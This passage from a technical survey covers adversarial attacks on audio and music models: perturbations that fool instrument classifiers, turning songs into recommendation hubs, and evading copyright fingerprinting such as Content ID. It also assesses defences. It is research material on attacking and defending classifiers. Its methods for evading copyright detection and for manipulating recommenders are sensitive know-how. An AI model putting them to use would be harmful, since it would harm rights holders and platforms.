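Xᵢ is the spectrogram of the original recording, computed with windows of i samples, and X̂ᵢ is the same for the altered recording. The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences over all frequencies and moments. The outer sum runs over six window lengths: 2,048, 1,024, 512, 256, 128 and 64 samples.

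The attack has to keep the difference small at all six window lengths, because a perturbation that goes unnoticed at one length may stand out at another. At 16,000 samples a second, the longest window can separate frequencies about 8 Hz apart but can locate a click only to within 128 milliseconds. The shortest can locate the click to within 4 milliseconds but can only separate frequencies at least 250 Hz apart.

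The logarithmic term penalizes changes to quiet parts of the sound more heavily. If a perturbation raises the strength of a frequency from 10 to 11, the first term is 1 and the logarithmic term is about 0.1. If it raises the strength from 0.01 to 1.01, the first term is still 1, but the logarithmic term is 4.6. The loss therefore pushes the perturbation towards the louder parts of the recording, where it is easier to hide. This works against the classifier's own logarithm, which makes its answer easiest to influence through the quiet parts.

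The loss also ignores phase, so it compares signals without requiring their waves to line up, as Schwär and Müller (2023) note in *Multi-Scale Spectral Loss Revisited*. Reversing the sign of every sample adds nothing to the loss, and people don't hear the change either. But the formula contains no masking threshold or threshold in quiet, so it is still a much cruder model of hearing than the one Qin and colleagues used for speech.

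### Results

How loud an attack is, and how often it works, depends on settings such as λ, α and ε. Prinz and Flexer tried many combinations. For each attack, they first looked for the quietest setting that changed the label of at least 150 of the 200 clips, and then for the quietest that changed at least 180. The targeted attacks had to produce one particular label, drawn at random for each clip from those the classifier had not given. The results in the journal version are:

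| Change to the clips | Labels changed, of 200 | Accuracy | Mean SNR | Amplitude relative to the recording | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.5% | | | |
| White noise | | 78.5% | 42.7 dB | 0.7% | |
| **At least 150 changed** | | | | | |
| FGSM | 153 | 25.0% | −7.7 dB | 244% | 1 |
| PGD | 152 | 17.1% | 40.1 dB | 1.0% | 16 |
| Squared-size | 153 | 20.1% | 44.2 dB | 0.6% | 51 |
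| Multi-scale | 164 | 16.7% | 43.8 dB | 0.6% | 72 |
| **At least 180 changed** | | | | | |
| FGSM | 179 | 13.0% | −24.8 dB | 1,744% | 1 |
| PGD | 191 | 2.6% | 16.5 dB | 15% | 2 |
| Squared-size | 180 | 9.4% | 43.0 dB | 0.7% | 66 |
| Multi-scale | 196 | 2.4% | 39.5 dB | 1.1% | 23 |

(The figures for the three iterative attacks are averages over five runs. FGSM never reached 180, so its last row shows the most it achieved.)

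White noise shows how much of the damage comes from adding any sound at all. At about the same loudness, the noise lowered the number of correct answers from 167 to 157, while the squared-size attack lowered it to about 19, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

Still, the instrument classifier was somewhat fragile even before anyone attacked it, since it lost ten correct answers to noise this faint. The sound-event classifiers that Subramanian and colleagues tested kept the right label for 98% of clips with slightly louder noise, at 40 dB, while the instrument classifier kept at most 94%.

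FGSM worked only with very loud perturbations. At −7.7 dB, the perturbation was 2.4 times as strong as the music, and at −24.8 dB it was 17 times as strong. According to the journal version, the instruments were still recognisable in the first case, but the sound was no longer meaningful in the second. The 179 successes are very weak evidence about the classifier, because changing a clip's label shows nothing when nobody could identify the clip.

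But the iterative attacks found quiet perturbations, at around 1%, for many of the same 200 clips, and a single step along the first gradient missed them. Carlini and Wagner had suspected, based on a single speech recording, that audio systems are too nonlinear for one-step attacks to work. These results support their suspicion with 200 clips on a different task, where the attack was untargeted and so should have been easier.

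### More clips or a quieter sound

Fooling more clips takes louder perturbations, because some clips are harder to fool than others. When the squared-size attack went from fooling 153 clips to 180, its perturbations became only 1.2 dB louder. When PGD went from 152 to 191, its perturbations became 15 times as strong.

PGD did so badly partly because it applies the same settings to every clip and has no term that favors quiet perturbations. With settings loud enough for the hardest clips, it needed a median of two steps, so on most clips it barely differed from FGSM. The way the settings were selected may also have made PGD look worse than it is. The chosen setting changed 191 labels when 180 would have been enough, which suggests that the search skipped the range in between. A finer search might have reached 180 at a much lower volume.

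The same problem complicates the comparison between the two targeted attacks. The squared-size attack was quieter, at 43.0 dB against 39.5, but the multi-scale attack succeeded on 16 more clips. Prinz and Flexer found both differences statistically significant. The additional clips were presumably among the hardest, so the results don't show which attack would be quieter at the same success rate.

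An average SNR covers only the successful attacks, so it means little without the number of successes. When Prinz and Flexer dropped the minimum, the best average for the squared-size attack rose to 46.9 dB, but the attack fooled the classifier on only 52 clips. The multi-scale attack reached an average of 64.3 dB, meaning the perturbation had less than a thousandth of the recording's amplitude, but it succeeded on only three clips.

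More steps don't always help when an attack has not yet succeeded on a clip. The squared-size attack often succeeded fairly soon or not at all within 500 steps, probably because of the balance between its two terms. Once the pull towards zero cancels the push towards the new label, the search stalls, and only a larger α or a new starting point can restart it.

SNR also unfairly favors the squared-size attack, because for a given clip an attack can change the ratio only through the size of δ. The multi-scale attack aims at something closer to hearing, which SNR doesn't measure. The benefit of this may be small, though. The second half of the multi-scale loss resembles log-spectral distance, which had a rank correlation of 0.32 with people's choices in listening tests by Liu, Sang and colleagues, compared with 0.26 for SNR. Those tests did not include gradient attacks.

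Prinz and Flexer judged by ear that perturbations near 40 dB were hardly audible, or sounded like faint high-frequency noise. Kereliuk's perturbations were also mostly at high frequencies. Both classifiers rescale each frequency band, which may be why this happened in both cases.

### How can accuracy fall below chance?

The gong is the most common instrument among the 200 test clips. A classifier that always answered "gong" would be right 12.5% of the time, so it seems odd that an attack can reduce accuracy to 2.4%.

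A classifier that guesses gets some clips right by chance. An attack removes most of these correct answers because it takes clips the classifier gets right and alters them to produce a wrong answer. If the attack succeeded on every such clip, any remaining correct answers would be accidental.

Accuracy after a targeted attack of this kind mostly reflects how often the attack failed. For the squared-size attack, simple arithmetic comes close to the reported accuracy of 9.4%. The attack failed on about 20 clips, which kept their original labels. Since the classifier was right 83.5% of the time, about 16.5 of those labels should be correct. The classifier was also originally wrong about 33 clips. For these, the randomly chosen target was the true instrument about one time in 11, so the attack accidentally corrected about 2.7 of them. The total is about 19 correct answers in 200, or 9.6%.

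FGSM, by contrast, left only 21 labels unchanged, yet 26 answers were correct after the attack, so it must have corrected at least five of the classifier's mistakes. As the untargeted perturbations got louder, the classifier increasingly labelled everything a gong, a harmonica or a hi-hat, which may be how some recordings of those instruments got the right label. The quieter attacks produced a wide variety of wrong labels, which suggests that they did more than mask the instrument with noise.

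### Turning everything into an accordion

An attack with random targets might do well because most of the targets happen to be easy. Prinz and Flexer therefore also tried to make the network label every clip as accordion, which had been one of the hardest labels to reach. Accordion is also the rarest of the 12 labels in the competition's training data, with 47 clips where most others have 75. Having fewer examples to learn from may be part of the difficulty.

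The classifier gives its answer an average probability of 0.93 on unaltered clips. For a clip of a hi-hat, it might give "hi-hat" 0.93 and "accordion" 0.002, which makes the cross-entropy for "accordion" 6.2. The squared-size attack starts with the perturbation δ at zero, computes how each sample affects the cross-entropy, and moves the samples in the directions that lower it. As δ grows, the squared-size term begins to pull back the samples that contribute little. The search ends when "accordion" overtakes "hi-hat", perhaps at 0.44 to 0.40, when the cross-entropy is 0.8. The clip still sounds like a hi-hat to a listener, perhaps with a little hiss.

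The classifier already called 12 of the 200 clips accordions, which left 188 to attack:

| Attack | Clips that became "accordion" | Mean SNR | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-size | 184 of 188 | 37.4 dB | 29 |
| Multi-scale | 181 of 188 | 37.6 dB | 33 |

The squared-size attack failed only on recordings of gongs and male singers. Male singing was also the only class with which PGD had noticeable difficulty at its quieter setting.

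At the average of 37.4 dB, the perturbation has 1.3% of the recording's amplitude, about twice as much as the squared-size attack needed for random targets. The increase may come partly from the difficult target and partly from the higher success rate, 98% against 90%. The level varies widely between clips, with a standard deviation of 10.7 dB, so perturbations at 0.4% and at 4.6% are both within the usual range. The louder ones may well be audible in a recording of a solo instrument.

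Accordion is only one target, but it is a hard one, and the random targets had already covered a variety of others. An attacker could therefore probably get almost any of the 12 labels for almost any clip. Prinz and Flexer did not try all 2,200 combinations of a clip and a wrong label. Kereliuk and colleagues had tried every combination in a smaller test with ten songs and ten genres.

### A narrow lead

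The classifier assigned the successful clips an average probability of only 0.44 for "accordion", less than half of what it usually assigns to its answers. With random targets, the two targeted attacks averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. These probabilities are low because the search stops as soon as the label changes.

Examples with such a narrow lead tend to be fragile, as Subramanian and colleagues' DeepFool examples were. Many of these would probably fail after compression or when played aloud in a room.

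The narrow lead also matters for the comparison with genre classifiers. Kereliuk's perturbations were often much louder, but many of his tests required a probability of 0.9. His most comparable test, with ten songs and a required probability of 0.5, gave an average of 34.5 dB. Prinz and Flexer's targeted attacks gave between 39.5 and 44.2 dB at similar or slightly lower probabilities. That is a modest improvement, and the task, the music and the network all differ.

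Kereliuk's convolutional network is a better comparison for the question he left open. With a random target and a required confidence of 0.5, the attack on it stopped at an average of 11.2 dB and still often failed. The instrument classifier is also convolutional and takes in 3.7 seconds at a time during training, longer than the 2.35 seconds of Kereliuk's genre network, yet the attack on it succeeded with perturbations about 40 times weaker. This strengthens the suspicion that Kereliuk's search was at fault, but only attacking his network with the newer method could settle the question.

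### Larger networks

All these results come from one network design and 799 clips. With so little training data, the classifier may have learned an unusually fragile way of recognizing an accordion. Later work has tested larger systems, though with different attacks.

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues attacked two well-known networks, PaSST and CNN14. The team took versions trained on AudioSet, a large general collection of sounds, and trained them further on NSynth, a set of 305,979 single notes from commercial sound libraries. Their attack strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, as a different microphone or room might, without adding noise.

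The attack applies a filter that multiplies each mel band of the spectrogram by one number for the whole clip. The filter has 128 numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14, whereas a waveform attack on a three-second clip can adjust 48,000. Each number starts at 1, which leaves the band unchanged, and must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At each step, the algorithm sums a band's gradients over time and moves its number up or down according to the sign of the total, but otherwise follows PGD.

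Even with small values of ε, accuracy fell clearly on instrument notes, spoken commands and everyday sounds. The gradient search did significantly better than random filters in every case except CNN14 on the instrument notes. The drop in accuracy in that case is therefore more evidence of the network's sensitivity to filtering in general than of the attack's effectiveness.

These networks and their training set are far larger than Prinz and Flexer's, so a shortage of data can't fully explain why instrument classifiers are fragile. But the attack is untargeted, so it doesn't show that someone could make PaSST output a chosen label such as "accordion". Filtering also matters more for instruments than for most sounds, because the balance between frequencies is part of what distinguishes a flute from an oboe. At ε = 1 the attack may silence a band completely, and a filter that strong may justify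 a different label. The results for small ε are more worrying. Dettmer and colleagues say that those filters are hard to notice, but they have not yet tested this with listeners.

*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) applies the iterative waveform attack to networks that rate how angry, sad or tender a piece of film music sounds. Because these networks output ratings rather than class labels, the attack maximises the error in the ratings.

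## Can music taggers, recommenders and song-matching systems be misled?

Music services use audio models to tag songs, choose what to play next and recognise copyrighted recordings, and some of these uses give people a reason to cheat.

### Adding one tag and keeping the rest

A tagger's labels don't compete with one another as a softmax classifier's do, so each tag has its own loss, usually the binary cross-entropy:

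$$\ell(p,t)=-t\log p-(1-t)\log(1-p)$$

Here p is the tagger's probability for the tag, and t is 1 if the tag should be present and 0 if it should not. An attacker who wants to add "accordion" to a rock song could set t to 1 for that tag and ignore the rest. But all the tags depend on the same layers of the network, so the perturbation will probably shift other tags too. To prevent this, the attacker can add a term that keeps them where they were:

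$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j\in T}\ell(p'_j,t_j)+\alpha\sum_{j\notin T}\ell(p'_j,p_j)$$

T is the set of tags to change, pⱼ is the probability of tag j for the original recording, and p′ⱼ is its probability for the altered one. The constant α sets how strictly the attack limits changes to the other tags.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a tag's raw score is p′ − t for a tag in T and α(p′ − p) for any other tag. Suppose the tagger starts with "rock" at 0.9 and "accordion" at 0.05. At first the loss pushes "accordion" up with a strength of 0.95 and leaves "rock" alone, because the score for "rock" has not changed. If "rock" then falls to 0.7 and α is 10, the loss pushes it back up with a strength of 2. This is stricter than necessary if the tagger shows every tag above 0.5, since "rock" would still appear at 0.7.

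Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, tested this kind of loss on sound-event detectors, which report when each of several overlapping sounds starts and stops. The output is a grid of yes-or-no answers, one for each type of sound at each moment. Their attack inserts or deletes one event, such as a three-second alarm, and tries to leave the rest of the grid unchanged. It also confines the perturbation to those three seconds. They compared it with a Carlini-Wagner-style attack that perturbs the whole clip and has no separate term to protect the other answers:

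| Detector | Attack | Intended answers changed | Other answers changed | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN, an older recurrent design | Carlini-Wagner style | 91.3% | 12.2% | 13.0 dB |
| CRNN | Su and colleagues | 81.8% | 5.2% | 20.2 dB |
| ATST-SED, a newer design | Carlini-Wagner style | 99.1% | 3.6% | 9.3 dB |
| ATST-SED | Su and colleagues | 91.8% | 0.7% | 13.6 dB |

The new attack makes fewer of the intended changes but also far fewer unintended ones. If the same rates applied to a tagger with 183 tags, adding one tag would change about nine others in the worse case and one in the better case. The perturbations are fairly loud, at 10% to 21% of the recording's amplitude.

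Su and colleagues also combine the two rates into a single score, the share of all answers that end up as the attacker wanted, and report 94.56% for CRNN and 99.11% for ATST-SED. This score is misleading because, judging by the published rates, the attacker wanted to change only 2% to 3% of the answers. An attack that changed nothing would score about 98% on CRNN and 97% on ATST-SED.

Because tags are related, changing one and keeping the rest fixed can also produce tags that don't fit together. *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an image attack that removed the label "bicycle" but left "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle". An attack on a music tagger might similarly remove "electric guitar" but keep "guitar", or add "heavy metal" without "rock". Someone checking the tags could notice the contradiction, so a careful attacker would let related tags change together.

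### How much is known about music taggers?

No one seems to have published an attack of this kind on a standard music tagger, although researchers have attacked multi-label image models since at least 2019 (*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*). When Won and colleagues compared the standard taggers, they tested them on audio with altered pitch or speed, a compressed volume range or added white noise, but not on adversarial examples.

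Music foundation models are large networks, trained on a great deal of music, that researchers adapt to tagging and other tasks. Direct evidence on whether they can be misled is missing too, but there is a reason to expect weaknesses. Liu and colleagues, who built their perceptual model on a foundation model called MERT, point out that its designers did not try to make it resist adversarial perturbations.

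The closest large-scale evidence comes from general sound taggers. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) attacked one trained on AudioSet, which has 527 labels. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is 1 if, for every label, the tagger ranks all clips with that label above all clips without it. Twenty steps of PGD lowered mAP from 0.383 to 0.183. *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020) reports similar drops for other designs, from 0.352 to 0.214 for a purely convolutional network and from 0.356 to 0.183 for one with a recurrent layer.

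These attacks make the tags worse overall without targeting a specific one. Li and colleagues also perturbed the mel features directly, so some of the altered inputs may not match any real sound. They found that the sounds of sirens, bells and crying children were harder to attack than those of traffic and machinery, which suggests that some tags would be much easier to remove than others.

Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, misled a detector that decides whether someone is singing in excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. Altering the waveform reversed its output for 60.5% of excerpts, with no sample changing by more than 1% of the largest possible value. Altering the spectrogram reversed it for 28.4%. The two attacks had different limits and settings, so the gap doesn't show that waveforms are easier to attack.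 The detector has only one output, so the experiment didn't test whether an attack can change one tag while keeping others fixed.

### How a recommender compares songs

*On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, which contains the instrument experiments, also describes an attack on the music recommender of the Soundpark, a website where the Austrian radio station FM4 let little-known artists upload their music. For each song, the site recommended the five that sounded most similar.

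The system, which has no neural network, takes the middle two minutes of a song and computes 20 MFCCs for each 46-millisecond window, giving about 5,200 columns of 20 numbers. It summarises the columns with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in 20 dimensions. Its parameters are the average of each MFCC, μ, and a table, Σ, of how much the MFCCs vary and how they vary together. Shuffling the columns would leave the Gaussian unchanged, so the system can't detect a melody.

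The distance between two songs is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For these Gaussians it works out as

$$D(x,t)=\tfrac14\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_x+\Sigma_x^{-1}\Sigma_t\big)+(\mu_x-\mu_t)^{\top}\big(\Sigma_x^{-1}+\Sigma_t^{-1}\big)(\mu_x-\mu_t)-40\Big]$$

The term with tr, which adds up the diagonal of a table, compares how the MFCCs vary in the two songs. The next term compares the average MFCCs and gives less weight to differences in MFCCs that vary a lot within the songs. Subtracting 40, twice the number of MFCCs, makes the distance zero for identical Gaussians.

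### Hubs

Some songs, called hubs, appear in the recommendations for very many other songs without sounding especially like them. This is a side effect of measuring distances in many dimensions. Suppose 200 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, described every song. The squared distance would average 400 between two songs, but only 200 between a song and the centre of the collection. With so many dimensions, distances vary little around their average. Even the nearest of 15,000 other songs would usually be at a squared distance above 250, so a song at the exact centre would be the nearest neighbour of almost every other song. This doesn't happen in two dimensions, because most songs have others very close to them. Real hubs are less extreme because real songs are less regular and none is exactly at the centre.

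The Soundpark collection had 15,750 songs, each with a list of five recommendations, so a song appeared in five lists on average. Prinz, Flexer and Widmer counted a song as a hub if it appeared in more than 25 lists. By that definition, 644 songs were hubs. Another 5,631, more than a third of the collection, appeared in no list.

### Turning a song into a hub

An artist whose song is never recommended could try to make it sound, to the system, like a hub. The attack minimises

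$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,D(x+\delta,\,h)$$

where h is the hub nearest to the original song. The gradient runs from the distance through the Gaussian and the MFCCs back to the samples. Every ten steps, the algorithm counts how many lists the altered song would appear in, and it stops once the song is a hub. It doesn't have to reach h, only to get close enough to the same crowded neighbourhood. Aiming at a random hub or the biggest one instead brought no significant improvement.

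Prinz, Flexer and Widmer tried five definitions of a hub, each with up to 500 steps per song:

| Lists a song must exceed to be a hub | Hubs before | Songs turned into hubs | Mean SNR | Mean number of lists after a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 644 | 6,381 | 39.1 dB | 48.5 |
| 50 | 203 | 4,313 | 38.8 dB | 85.3 |
| 75 | 83 | 3,080 | 38.8 dB | 119.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 2,357 | 38.7 dB | 153.1 |
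| 125 | 14 | 2,244 | 38.5 dB | 183.0 |

Under the usual definition of a hub, the attack worked for 42% of the songs that were not already hubs. Over 90% of the songs gained at least some recommendations. The perturbations had about 1% of the music's amplitude. The researchers themselves often could not hear them, or heard faint high-frequency noise in quiet passages.

The researchers counted the 6,381 successes by altering one song at a time and comparing it with an otherwise unaltered collection. These songs could not all succeed at once, because the lists have 78,750 places in total and at most about 3,000 songs can appear in more than 25 lists at the same time. Each place a song gains is taken from another song, so most of the benefit would disappear if many artists used the attack.

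The experiment counted places in recommendation lists, not plays, although the abstract describes the attack as "artificially boosting playcounts". A song that appears in 48 lists is still missing from more than 99% of all the lists. The attacker also needs a lot of information, because the algorithm uses the distance to every song in the collection. Prinz, Flexer and Widmer suggest that someone without this access could query the recommender to find songs that come up often and use those as targets, but they didn't test this.

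### A defence that looks at both songs

The usual way to make a network more robust is to train it on adversarial examples, which is impossible here because the recommender has no trained parameters. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022), in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, changed the distance instead, using an existing method called Mutual Proximity. For two songs x and t in a collection of n, it is

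$$\mathrm{MP}(x,t)=\frac{\big|\{j: d_{x,j}>d_{x,t}\}\cap\{j: d_{t,j}>d_{t,x}\}\big|}{n}$$

where d is the original distance. This is the share of songs that are farther from x than t is and also farther from t than x is. The new distance is 1 − MP, so two songs are close only if each is among the other's near neighbours.

A hub is close to many songs, but most of them are not among its own nearest neighbours. Suppose that in a collection of 5,000 songs, a hub is the nearest song to x, but 1,000 songs are nearer to the hub than x is. The MP of x and the hub is then at most 0.8, so their new distance is at least 0.2. Suppose also that another song, y, is the 20th nearest to x, and x is the 10th nearest to y. At most 28 other songs are then nearer to x or y than the two are to each other, so their new distance is at most about 0.006, and the recommender ranks y above the hub.

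On 5,000 Soundpark songs, the defence helped even without an attacker. It cut the number of hubs from 202 to 3 and the share of songs that were never recommended from 33.3% to 8.2%. One measure of retrieval accuracy rose from 43.7% to 47.7%.

To test the defence fairly, Hoedt and colleagues adapted the attack to it. One version still uses the old distance to move the song towards a hub, but stops only when the song is a hub under the new distance. A second version minimises the new distance directly. That distance relies on counting songs, which has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces the count with a smooth approximation. They also ran the second version without the penalty on loudness.

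| Recommender | What the attack minimises | Songs turned into hubs | Mean SNR | Mean number of lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Old distance and loudness | 44.1% | 39.0 dB | 41.7 |
| Defended | Old distance and loudness | 2.5% | 28.3 dB | 25.9 |
| Defended | New distance and loudness | 0.4% | 42.9 dB | 26.5 |
| Defended | New distance only | 5.7% | 20.4 dB | 26.1 |

Most of the attacks failed, and those that succeeded barely passed the threshold of 25 lists. The most successful version needed perturbations at almost 10% of the music's amplitude, which listeners would notice.

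A stronger attack might do better. The approximation uses the hyperbolic tangent, which is almost flat once two distances differ by more than about 3, so many songs in the collection may contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The attack also aims at a single song, although being close to one song matters less under the new distance. An attacker could instead look for a position that makes the altered song a mutual neighbour of as many others as possible. The success rate also counts a song that goes from no lists to 20 as a failure, so it misses smaller gains.

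Mutual Proximity can also repair the damage after an attack. When Hoedt and colleagues applied it to the 2,206 hubs created on the undefended system, 99.4% became ordinary songs again, though the attack in that test was not designed to get around the defence. The exact method compares every pair of songs, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the collection's size, but faster approximations exist for large catalogues.

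### Hubs in text search

Many newer search systems use neural networks that turn sounds and texts into vectors in a shared space, so a user can type "soothing jazz" and get the recordings with the nearest vectors. These systems have hubs too. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) averaged the vectors of 100 typical queries and used PGD to move a recording's vector towards that average. In one illustration, an altered recording of a barking dog becomes a good match for "A classical concert" and "Funky disco beats".

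Researchers added one altered recording to a collection of 816 sound clips, and it became the top result for 52% of queries with the ImageBind encoder and 58% with AudioCLIP. Before the recording was added, ImageBind ranked the right clip first for only 11% of queries and AudioCLIP for only 6%, so the altered recording had only weak matches to outrank. The clips were everyday sounds, and a service that searches only music might behave differently.

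Zhang and colleagues criticise the Soundpark attack for assuming that the attacker has access to natural hubs, which their own method doesn't need. They also call the attack incompatible with systems based on neural encoders. That seems too strong, since an attacker could follow an encoder's gradient towards a hub just as well as a Gaussian's.

A defence other than Mutual Proximity, tested on image search, lowers the score of any item that matches too many typical queries. It cut the rate at which hubs aimed at every query came first from 85% to 0%. But hubs aimed at one group of related queries still came first for 95% of that group. An attacker promoting a song might only want to reach fans of one style, and nobody has tested Mutual Proximity against such an attack.

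### Rewriting passages of a song

The attack in *MAIA* by Liu and colleagues replaces parts of a song instead of adding noise to all of it. It first finds the passages that most affect the model's output. With access to the model's parameters, it uses gradients to identify which parts of the spectrogram most support the current output. Without access, it silences half a second at a time, measures how much the loss rises, and then divides the most important stretch into smaller pieces.

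GACELA, a generator designed to fill gaps in music, then rewrites these passages to fit the sound around them. In the white-box version, the attack changes the new passage along the gradient and passes it through the generator again to keep it natural. The loss as printed would make the correct answer more likely, but the text describes the opposite. The black-box version can query the model up to 1,000 times. It creates many candidate passages, keeps those that mislead the model most and uses them to guide the next round.

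The targets were a GTZAN genre classifier and CoverHunter, which finds different performances of the same song. The table gives accuracy for the genre classifier and mean average precision (mAP) for CoverHunter. ZOO is an older attack that estimates gradients from queries.

| Attack | Access | Success, covers | mAP, covers | Success, genre | Accuracy, genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.845 | | 82.8% |
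| PGD | White-box | 82.1% | 0.619 | 84.6% | 55.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner style | White-box | 88.5% | 0.560 | 89.1% | 51.2% |
| MAIA | White-box | 92.8% | 0.488 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| ZOO | Black-box | 74.9% | 0.639 | 72.4% | 65.4% |
| MAIA | Black-box | 80.1% | 0.594 | 77.9% | 60.1% |

The genre figures contradict each other. Liu and colleagues define success as the share of test songs that the model gets wrong after the attack. If that share is 93.5%, accuracy can't be above 6.5%, yet they report 46.6%. The success rates in the paper's text, 93.5% for covers and 94.5% for genres, are also slightly higher than those in its table. The white-box attacks rank in the same order on every measure, and so do the black-box attacks, so these rankings are more believable than the exact numbers.

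The comparison also favours MAIA, because Liu and colleagues allowed every white-box attack only ten steps. Prinz and Flexer had allowed up to 500, and their Carlini-Wagner-style attack typically needed more than 50. The black-box result matters more in practice because the attack doesn't require the model's parameters. However, listeners rated its sound quality lower, at 3.6 for covers and 3.3 for genres, compared with 4.0 and 3.8 for the white-box version. All of these attacks are untargeted, so they don't show that someone could make a song match a particular cover or genre.

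### Recognising copyrighted songs

Upload sites use audio fingerprinting to find copyrighted music. The software reduces each recording to a compact set of features and looks for matches in a library. The method published by Shazam, a song-identification app, uses the positions of peaks in the spectrogram as features because they tend to survive noise.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) tested whether copyright detection systems resist adversarial examples. Commercial systems are secret, so the researchers built a stand-in based on the published fingerprinting method. Because finding peaks has no useful gradient, they expressed the calculation as a small neural network and smoothed the peak-picking step. This let them search for perturbations that changed a song's fingerprint.

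Examples made on this stand-in also misled two deployed systems, the recognition website AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID. The changes that misled AudioTag were not easy to notice. Content ID was considerably more robust, and the changes that misled it were quite noticeable, although people could still recognise the songs immediately. The researchers informed the affected parties before publication.

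The test covered only two songs, so it gives no success rate. Random noise also defeated both systems once its peak was three to four times as high as the adversarial perturbation's. The perturbation's advantage over noise was therefore much smaller than in white-box attacks such as those on the instrument classifier. The stand-in was probably only a rough match for the real systems, and a closer one might allow quieter perturbations.

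Saadatpanah and colleagues give several reasons why copyright detection is especially vulnerable. People upload files directly, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive a loudspeaker and a microphone. Most uploads also match nothing in the library, and a false match can block a legitimate video. The system therefore has to require high confidence before declaring a match, so an attacker only has to lower that confidence.

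Companies may have changed their systems a lot since 2019. Research on fingerprinting has moved towards neural networks that learn to give an original and a distorted copy similar fingerprints. *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025) builds on networks already trained on music and tests them with a broad range of distortions and manipulations. Systems that resist ordinary distortion may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, as Whisper was easy to attack even though it handled noise well.

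### Who would gain?

Many researchers attack music systems mainly to understand how the models work, rather than out of concern for security. Kereliuk and colleagues wanted to know whether genre classifiers had learned anything about music. Praher and colleagues used their attack to check whether a popular method of explaining a model's decisions finds the real causes of those decisions, and Hoedt and colleagues used one in 2025 to probe models of musical emotion. Prinz, Flexer and Widmer acknowledge that people in their field don't usually regard adversarial examples as a security problem, but they present the recommender attack as a reason to reconsider.

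The sceptics are probably right about genre and instrument classifiers, at least when nothing depends on the label. If a service chose songs for playlists by their tags, a musician would have a reason to trick the classifier into adding a popular tag, but the attack needed to do this has not been tested on music.

The motive for attacking copyright detection is clearer, because someone who uploads a protected song can benefit from a single successful attack. The 2019 experiment required neither the system's parameters nor access to its library, but fooling YouTube's system meant audibly damaging the song. That system had already generated more than $3 billion for copyright holders by then, so its owner and the music industry also have good reason to improve it.

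Zhang and colleagues argue that the incentive to attack recommenders is economic, because streaming platforms already have to fight people who manipulate them to promote their own music. There was little money to be made on the Soundpark, where visitors could download everything for free, and its recommender went offline in early 2021 when browsers dropped Adobe Flash. Attackers could gain more from a commercial service, but many of these services also base recommendations on what people with similar tastes have played. Altering a song's sound doesn't change those listening records, so the song would still need plays from real or fake listeners to rise in that part of the system.

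## Which defences hold up?

In 2019, Yang and colleagues proposed a simple test for adversarial speech. Software transcribes the first part of a recording by itself and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Ordinary speech gives nearly the same words both times. An adversarial perturbation works on the recording as a whole, so cutting the recording short tends to disrupt the hidden sentence. The test did well against existing attacks and against some that its designers had adapted to it. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) reports that other researchers then included cuts of several lengths in the attack's loss function and evaded the test every time with very little extra noise.

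A defence has to be tested against an adaptive attack, one designed by someone who knows how the defence works. An attacker with no limit on loudness can always succeed by replacing the recording with a different one, so the test results should include how loud the perturbation was as well as how often the attack succeeded.

The cost on ordinary recordings matters too, because nearly all recordings are ordinary. Suppose a defence adds c percentage points to the WER on ordinary speech and removes g points under attack. It reduces the total number of errors only if the share of recordings that are adversarial, f, satisfies

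$$f > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

If a defence costs 5 points and saves 45, more than one recording in ten has to be adversarial before it pays off. (This treats all errors as equal, though one planted command may do more harm than many misheard words.)

Detectors can raise far too many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million recordings a day, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary recordings will raise about 10,000 false alarms to find 90 attacks.

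### Training music models on adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The goal is to find parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is itself an attack, so training has to attack the model again and again as it changes.

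Kereliuk and colleagues tried adversarial training on their genre classifiers in 2015. Their full attack was too slow to run inside the training loop, so they perturbed training inputs with a single gradient step towards a random genre and trained the network to give the right genre anyway. The table shows the results of trying to force wrong answers from the trained networks with the full attack.

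| Network | Training | Accuracy, ordinary music | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-column | Ordinary | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Single-column | Adversarial | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

The networks lost 7 or 8 points of accuracy on ordinary music and gained almost no robustness. This attack had no loudness limit, so robustness is better measured by the SNR, which barely changed.

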